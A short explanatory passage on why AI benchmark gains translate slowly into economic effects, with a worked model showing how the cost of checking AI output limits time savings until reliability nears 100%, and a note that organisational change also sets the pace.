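### From ability to economic effect

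None of these milestones is the same as transformative AI, which requires a change in the economy. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason the economic effect lags behind test scores. Work that meets 65% of an employer's requirements still fails, and someone has to find and correct the mistakes.

Suppose that a task takes a person ten hours, that checking an AI system's attempt takes two, and that the person starts again whenever the attempt fails. The person's average time is then:

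2 + 10 × chance of failure

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the person redoes the whole task if the attempt fails. The average time is then seven hours at a 50% success rate, a saving of 30%. It falls to four hours at 80% and 2.1 hours at 99%. Nearly all of those 2.1 hours are spent on checking, which people can stop only when they trust the results enough. A small improvement in reliability near 100% can therefore have a larger economic effect than a big improvement at lower success rates. In work where checking takes almost as long as doing the task, there may be hardly any saving until people can stop checking.

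Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly those capabilities have effects. A company may have to reorganise a job, change its software and decide who is responsible for errors before a capable system saves it any money. Trends in time horizons, index points and loss don't measure how long those changes take.
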